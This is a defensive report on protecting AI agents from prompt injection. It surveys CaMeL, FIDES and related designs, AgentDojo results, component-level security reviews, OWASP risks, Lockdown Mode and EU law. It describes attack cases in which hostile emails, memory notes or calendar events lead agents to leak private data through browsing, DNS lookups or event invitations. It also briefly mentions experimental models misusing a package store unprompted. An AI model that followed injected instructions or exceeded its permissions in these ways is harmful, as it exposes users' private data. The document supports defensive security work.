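Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is ordinary code that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. For this request, the policy could allow the email only if the recipient already has permission to read the document. Bob may have that permission, but the attacker does not, so the interpreter blocks an email to the attacker or asks the user to confirm it. This confirmation question can be more reliable than the one in Yair's attack on Gemini, because ordinary code can write it.

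The attacker can still change the document's name. Bob would then receive the wrong document, but it would be one he already had permission to read.

Separating the two models may also improve privacy. The quarantined model does the easier work, so it could be small enough to run on the user's own device. The company running the larger privileged model would then receive the request but not the notes.

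### FIDES: planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system Microsoft researchers built on the same idea. Its planning model does not have to write the whole plan in advance, because it receives each tool's result before choosing the next tool. When a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it.

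FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. When it combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either one was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if Alice, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. One policy permits an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of action. Another permits sending data only to people its label allows to read it.

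For Bob's document, the planner would never read the notes, so a hostile line in them could not make it choose a different tool. But FIDES can also require the recipient to come from a trusted source. It would then refuse an address taken from the notes, even if the notes were harmless, and the user would have to supply the address. This gives stronger protection than a check on the document's readers, but it interrupts the user.

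Some requests depend on what a message says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if one of the last three emails asks for it. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, which gives the planner at most one bit of information from the emails, too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planner passes it to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting, but not an unrelated action.

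The planner can also open a variable and read the full text. From then on, FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks actions with serious consequences.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messages. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, each pairing an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the outcome, such as whether the agent transferred money, so no language model has to judge the result.

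In Costa and colleagues' tests, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With FIDES but without its policies, 21 succeeded, and with the policies none did. The agent also completed many fewer tasks with the policies, as these completion rates without any attack show.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
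|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES therefore lets an agent complete more tasks under strict policies, but still far fewer than an unprotected agent. Some of this gap arose because GPT-4o confused variable names and called tools it did not need. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The rest of the gap was intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

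Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction in CaMeL's AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run it, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the 629 cases.

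A score of zero on AgentDojo would be weak evidence of security by itself, because Nasr and colleagues showed that defences with such results can quickly fail against adaptive attacks. The twelve defences they broke all depended on a model or classifier recognising or resisting the hostile text. CaMeL's protection depends on which component receives the text and on rules in ordinary code, and rewording an email changes neither. An attacker would have to find a mistake in the code or the policies, or a harmful action that the policies allow.

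### Agents that pass text to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues found such a mistake when several CaMeL agents worked together. In their test, one agent coordinated a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider.

The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text as untrusted, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent planned from the whole request as if it were its user's words, so its plan included the outsider's email. Gemini's Calendar agent had similarly exposed the central model to an invitation by returning the invitation's title in an answer.

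Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The drop in completed tasks was modest for the strongest models and generally larger for weaker ones.

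Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks a plan before the interpreter runs any of it. It converts the plan into a diagram of all the orders in which the steps could happen, and a verification tool searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule, such as sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If the tool finds one, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the forbidden step, after earlier steps had run. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops in the plan, so it may reject some safe plans.

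*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies these designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Compared with an unprotected agent, it reports an overhead of 1.88 times the tokens (the units of text a model processes) for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version calls the planner again with the full history at every step. Attackers could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked in the wrong place while following a legitimate plan. Stronger checks on the screen's contents missed some manipulated images.

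### What an attacker can still do

None of these designs guarantees a faithful summary. A hostile email can make the quarantined model leave out a message or invent one, and the assistant will pass the result to the user, as in the phishing emails Barracuda found. Costa and colleagues allow such changes because they trigger no forbidden action. FIDES could require messages to contain only trusted text, but then it could not send anyone a summary of mail from strangers. Training is more useful here, since a model that ignores the hostile email's instructions will write a faithful summary.

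FIDES also does not prevent every leak through the choice of actions, because its guarantee covers only data that an action carries directly. An attacker who can watch the order of an agent's tool calls may still learn something from it. ZombieAgent exploited a similar weakness in ChatGPT by spelling out private data through a choice of web addresses.

The policies must also be correct. CaMeL depends on people to write and maintain them, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can. A policy that treats a new calendar event as harmless would allow the leak Miggo demonstrated, but treating the event as a message to everyone who can read it would prevent the leak. Policies that are too strict bring back constant approval requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python is a poor basis for strong guarantees because its flexibility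 makes programs hard to analyse before they run.

The hardest tasks for these designs have legitimate instructions from someone other than the user, like the emailed to-do list in Progent's example. The assistant could show the list and ask the user to adopt it as a request, which works for three clear items but less well for a long thread. Otherwise it has to let the email influence its actions and rely on the model's training. Newer benchmarks include more tasks of this kind. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions in tasks such as shopping and working on GitHub.

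Planning from the user's prompt alone is safe only if the user wrote it. In the Reprompt attack, someone else wrote the prompt, and the same is true when a user pastes one in from a forum, though CaMeL's policies might still block a leak.

Other flaws lie in components the policies don't cover. In Check Point's package-store attack on ChatGPT, CaMeL's interpreter could have checked a request to run a program in the container, but not every connection the program made while running. Such policies also can't stop thieves who use stolen tokens, as in the Drift case.

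## Reviewing an assistant component by component

To find the flaws that designs like CaMeL don't cover, a security team has to examine the whole platform, including parts that have little to do with the model. In a component-level review, the team lists every separately built part, works out how an attacker could use it, and tests the control that should stop the attack.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that every component of an AI agent widens the attack surface. It advises organisations to put controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system.

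### How a review works

The team starts with a diagram of the platform that shows every component, the data that passes between them and the trust boundaries. For each component, they work out who can write to it, what it can reach and where it can send data. The team then identifies the control that should prevent misuse and checks whether that control runs in ordinary program code or depends on the model's decisions, which an attacker can influence with a carefully worded email.

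Each control also needs a test that could show it failing. To test a block on outside images, for example, a tester can put an image from their own server into an answer and check whether the server receives a request. Testers also often plant an invented secret, such as a fake account number, in a test mailbox. If the secret turns up on a server or in an account that should not have it, data has leaked, whatever route it took.

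The safest assumption is that the model has already obeyed the attacker. A tester can replace the model with a short script that requests whatever a hijacked model might request, and one attempt usually shows whether the assistant's code blocks a particular request. Testing the real model is much less conclusive. If an attack works 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that 50 attempts will all fail, and it takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Tests of the real model are still necessary for things code cannot check, such as whether a summary is faithful.

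### A worked example

Suppose a company offers an assistant that summarises email, manages a calendar, adapts its answers to the user's search history, opens web pages, remembers facts and runs code in a container. Its Gmail token is read-only, but its calendar token also allows changes. The company's draft review might look like the table below, which has no row for the model because the review assumes that an attacker controls it.

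| Component | Who can write to it | What it can reach | Ways out | Control | Test result that would show the control failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail connector | Anyone who can email the user | The whole mailbox | None, because the token is read-only | Code fetches only messages from the dates in the user's request | During a request about today, the script obtains a message from last year |
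| Calendar connector | Anyone who can send an invitation | All the user's events | Events that other people can read | Code makes new events private and without guests, unless the user approves the full text and guest list | The script writes the secret into a new event, and a second test account can read it |
| Search history | The user, and web pages that make the browser run a search | Past searches | None of its own | The platform passes on only searches the user typed | A test page submits a search, which then appears in the model's input |
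| Browsing tool | The owner of any page it opens | The public web | The address of each page it requests | Code allows only stored copies of pages once the assistant has read mail or calendar entries | After reading an email, the script requests a page from the tester's server, which records the visit |
| Memory | The user, and the model when it saves a note | Notes from earlier chats | Every later chat | Code saves a note only after the user approves its exact wording | Text in an uploaded file produces a new note without approval |
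| Code container | The model, and anyone whose file the user uploads | Files in the current chat | Any connection the network permits | The network blocks all outgoing traffic, including name lookups | A program looks up a name in the tester's domain, and the tester's name server records it |
| Display | The model | The user's browser | Images, links and page previews | The display loads nothing from outside and shows links as plain text | The tester's server receives a request while an answer is appearing |
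| Credential store | The login system | Every connected account | The connectors | Each token has its own encryption, with the keys in another system | Someone with a full copy of the store can read a token |
| Logs | Every component, and outsiders whose text it records | Copies of requests and answers | Staff, monitoring tools, other assistants | Code removes tokens and message text before saving an entry | A search of the logs finds the secret or a token |

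A test can miss a leak if it checks the wrong channel or runs too late. ChatGPT's container would have passed a test that tried only an ordinary web request, because the request would have failed, as OpenAI intended. Check Point Research got data out through name lookups, so the test has to include those. A check of Copilot's finished answers would have missed SearchLeak, in which the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing.

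The Gmail control is the weakest in the table. It works for "summarise this morning's mail", but a question about what the landlord agreed to gives no date, so the connector may have to search the whole mailbox. For such requests, protection depends on the components that data could leave through.

### Pairs of components

A leak requires hostile text, private data and a way to send that data out. Email often supplies the first two, so the attacker needs only one more component. The nine components in the table form 36 pairs, and a team can begin with those in which one component holds private data and the other can send data out. In this example, several pairs fail even though each component would pass if tested alone.

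**Memory and browsing.** The browsing control takes effect once the assistant has read mail or calendar entries. But the platform supplies memories and search history at the start of every chat, so a hostile web page can make the model put a remembered home address into its next page request. Tenable got saved information out of Gemini through its browsing tool in much the same way. The company could count memories and past searches as private data, but that would switch off live browsing in almost every chat. Opening live pages only in chats without access to either would be more practical.

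**Gmail and calendar.** The assistant cannot send email. But Google Calendar can email invitations to an event's guests, so an assistant that can add guests can send text to any address. The company requires the user's approval for new events, which the attack Miggo published relied on, but not for changes to existing ones. A hijacked model could copy a private email into the description of a meeting that already has outside guests. The user's approval should therefore be required for changes too.

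**Memory and Gmail.** A user might approve a harmless-looking memory that tells the assistant to check mail on a certain subject before answering. The attacker can then send new instructions by email at any time, as in ZombieAgent. Code could prevent this by supplying memories only as facts and never letting them start an action. Testers also need to try each pair of components in both orders, because OpenAI's ban on combining memory with connectors worked in only one order.

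**Code container and display.** The container has no network connection and the display loads nothing from outside, but a program in the container can create a document with the secret hidden in a link. The secret can leak when someone opens the document elsewhere or a background service processes it. In ReLeak, this happened with Copilot up to eight minutes after the chat ended. A tester who checks the receiving server only immediately after the chat would miss such a delayed leak.

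Pairs do not cover everything either. Nine components also form 84 groups of three, and some failures depend on timing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" because many risks arise from interactions. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, maps which part of the system controls which action, and looks for four ways in which a control can go wrong. Each has an example among the attacks on AI products:

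- **It is missing when the system needs it.** Meta's support system sent password links without comparing the email addresses.
- **It acts when it should not.** Copilot's page ran the text in a link as if the user had submitted it.
- **It acts at the wrong time.** Copilot made page code in its answers harmless only after the browser had already acted on it.
- **It stops too soon.** Copilot removed a secret from its first web request but left it in the second.

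This method would lead a team to ask when a control runs and for how long, which the table's columns leave out. It takes more work, though, and the agencies report no results from using it on an AI assistant.

### Google's assessment of apps that read Gmail

Google classes eight Gmail scopes as restricted, including full, read-only and metadata access, and checks outside apps before they can use them. According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, a developer must explain why narrower scopes would not be enough and provide a video of a user granting access and the app using each scope. If the app can access the data from or through a company's server, a Google-approved independent assessor must also examine its security. The company must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, and possibly sooner if it adds a restricted scope.

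Most email assistants fall under the rule because they send message text to a model on a server. The rule exempts apps used only by their maker and a few acquaintances, and apps a company builds for its own staff. Someone who builds an agent for their own mailbox can therefore give it full access without an assessment.

The assessors use the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), a standard from the App Defense Alliance, which Google, Meta and Microsoft back. The alliance's *CASA requirements* takes its list from a web application checklist by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The alliance cut the list from 134 requirements to 73 in 2023, and its *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) states that an app has to meet all 73. A developer's existing certifications can count towards some of them.

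An authorised laboratory does the testing. App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* describes two levels that have the same requirements but use different testing methods. At the higher level, the laboratory tests the app, the infrastructure it runs on and everywhere it stores user data. Google chooses the level, and the alliance suggests basing the choice on factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of users. Google's *Security Assessment*, which still uses an older system of tiers, says that an app can move to a stricter tier from one year to the next and stays in the strictest tier once it is there.

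The *CASA self survey*, a questionnaire from the security testing company Bishop Fox, covers areas such as access control, encryption of stored data, protection of private data and file handling. Several of its requirements apply to the imaginary assistant, including those on encryption, which concern its credential store, and those against server-side request forgery, the type of flaw that turned Teams and Bing into relays.

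The assessment does not yet appear to cover how a model behaves. The questionnaire refers to version 4.0 of OWASP's checklist, which came out in 2019, before assistants like ChatGPT existed. The Linux Foundation said in May, in *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026), that a security assessment for AI was still under development. An assistant could therefore protect its tokens well, pass the assessment and still follow instructions in a stranger's email. The rule also concerns data that passes through a third party's servers, so it presumably does not apply to Gemini, which runs on Google's own servers.

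### OWASP's ten risks and government advice

OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports that the list draws on real incidents and flaws from 2025, including EchoLeak. The table shows how each risk applies to the imaginary assistant.

| OWASP risk | What it could mean for the imaginary assistant |
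|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hostile email or invitation changes what the assistant is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | The model uses the calendar or the browsing tool to pass on private data |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone acts through the user's token |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A package in the container has a flaw or contains hostile code |
| Unexpected code execution | Text from an email runs as a program |
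| Memory and context poisoning | A planted note influences later chats |
| Insecure communication between agents | Little for now, because the assistant is a single agent |
| Cascading failures | A false note ends up in summaries, events and further notes |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The user acts on a false summary |
| Rogue agents | The assistant causes harm without an outside attacker |

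The company's review has no row for the packages its container uses, so the team should add one. None of the tests would detect a false summary, because no data leaves when the assistant produces one. The team also assumes that an attacker is behind any misbehaviour, but OpenAI's experimental models misused a package store in 2026 without an attacker.

OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes further than least privilege, since the imaginary assistant may need permission to add events but should not necessarily add them without asking. In OWASP's other list, for all applications built on language models, excessive agency rose from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Prompt injection and the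 disclosure of sensitive information remained the top two.

The government guidance is stricter. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency and the four other countries' agencies. The agencies tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out connecting an agent to almost any working inbox. The guidance is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. Many companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot already far exceed its limits.

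Much of the practical advice is still useful to those companies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They recommend that the system check permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval, and that agents have no write access to logs. They also recommend that organisations follow the zero-trust principles of the US standards agency NIST, under which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network.

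The agencies' example shows why it matters to check permissions at every request. An organisation adds an outside scheduling tool to its customer-support agent and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can then use the agent's old approvals to reach customer accounts, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Lockdown Mode

For people at high risk, a vendor can remove components instead of relying on controls to secure them. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, which it introduced in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans and extended to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people do not need it.

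OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes how the mode restricts ChatGPT. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests to outside sites. Deep Research and agent mode are off. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers, and it cannot download files for analysis. Users cannot give code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, access to the network. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change something in them, when these conflict with its protections. The link to bank accounts and the shopping agents do not work.

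Users lose much of what makes a connected assistant useful when they turn on Lockdown Mode. Search results may be out of date, and ChatGPT cannot research a question at length or carry out tasks on websites. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported in June that personal accounts could still use connectors for data that ChatGPT had already synced. ChatGPT might therefore be able to answer a question about last month's email but not about this morning's.

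Lockdown Mode removes ways for data to leave the assistant, but hostile text can still reach the model by most routes, including uploaded files and stored web pages, and distort an answer. Memory works as before, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. If that chat can read notes from locked chats, private data from them ends up in a chat with live browsing. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

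In organisation-managed workspaces, the mode does not switch off every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones remain. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions that change something in an app unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. The Gemini leak through a new calendar event shows what can happen otherwise.

Willison (2026) approves of the mode because fixed rules enforce it, so an injection cannot persuade a model to ignore them. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI nearly concedes this by labelling some network features "Elevated Risk" and saying the industry has not yet fully dealt with their risks.

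ChatGPT's lockdown mode has failed at least once. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point Research found ChatGPT's preview of web pages could open a new window outside the restrictions. In the older desktop app, chat data could leave this way without a click once the victim was talking to a custom GPT made by the attacker. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that OpenAI withdrew the two permissions responsible on 18 September 2026, and that the method failed when Check Point tried it again. OpenAI had restricted the tools that obviously contact the internet, but the preview was part of the display. OpenAI's help page now warns that risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", which is the reason to review components in pairs.

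### What European law requires

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take security measures that suit the risk. Its examples include encryption and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. The duty applies to the company that runs an assistant and to an employer that connects staff mailboxes to it, but not to someone who uses an assistant for purely personal purposes. An employer that had never tested its assistant would find it hard to show that it had complied, although the article does not require a component-by-component review.

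The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of a fix becoming available. An assistant's phone or desktop app falls under the Act, but a service that people use only through a website may not. Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027.

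The reporting duty would not have covered most of the flaws in Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, even if it had applied earlier, because only researchers are known to have exploited them. An attack like the one on Meta's support assistant is closer to what the duty covers, since hackers were exploiting a fault in a live product.

The EU's AI Act also sets cybersecurity requirements for systems it classes as high-risk and for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. The model inside an assistant may fall under the second set, which concerns the protection of the model and its physical infrastructure. An assistant that summarises email would not normally be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for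 AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### What a review can miss

A yearly assessment can go out of date quickly. A vendor that changes its platform every week will make about fifty changes between CASA assessments. The description of Lockdown Mode also changed. In June, according to The Decoder, the mode blocked live connector access and changes in connected apps on personal accounts. According to the help page in early December, it blocks them when they conflict with its protections, which makes it harder for users to predict what will work.

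The script tests in the worked example could run automatically after every change. They would catch a control that had stopped working, but they would not find a new component missing from the table.

Outsiders also cannot inspect a vendor's internal services. A company that uses Copilot could not have listed the background service that opened files in ReLeak, and ChatGPT's users had no reason to know that their containers shared a package store. A customer can still plant an invented secret in a test account and watch for it on its own server. If the secret arrives, there is a leak, but one failed attempt does not rule out a leak.

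Reviewers mostly look for the kinds of flaw they already know about, and they can miss even those. Sending data through domain name lookups was already a known technique when Check Point used it on ChatGPT. Flaws in new abilities are harder to spot, and the privacy risk of adding a calendar event looked negligible until Miggo's attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that tests of AI agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

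Blocking everything outside a short list of exceptions is the best protection against routes nobody has thought of. The exceptions need the closest review, because Teams and Bing were both on Microsoft's list of trusted servers.
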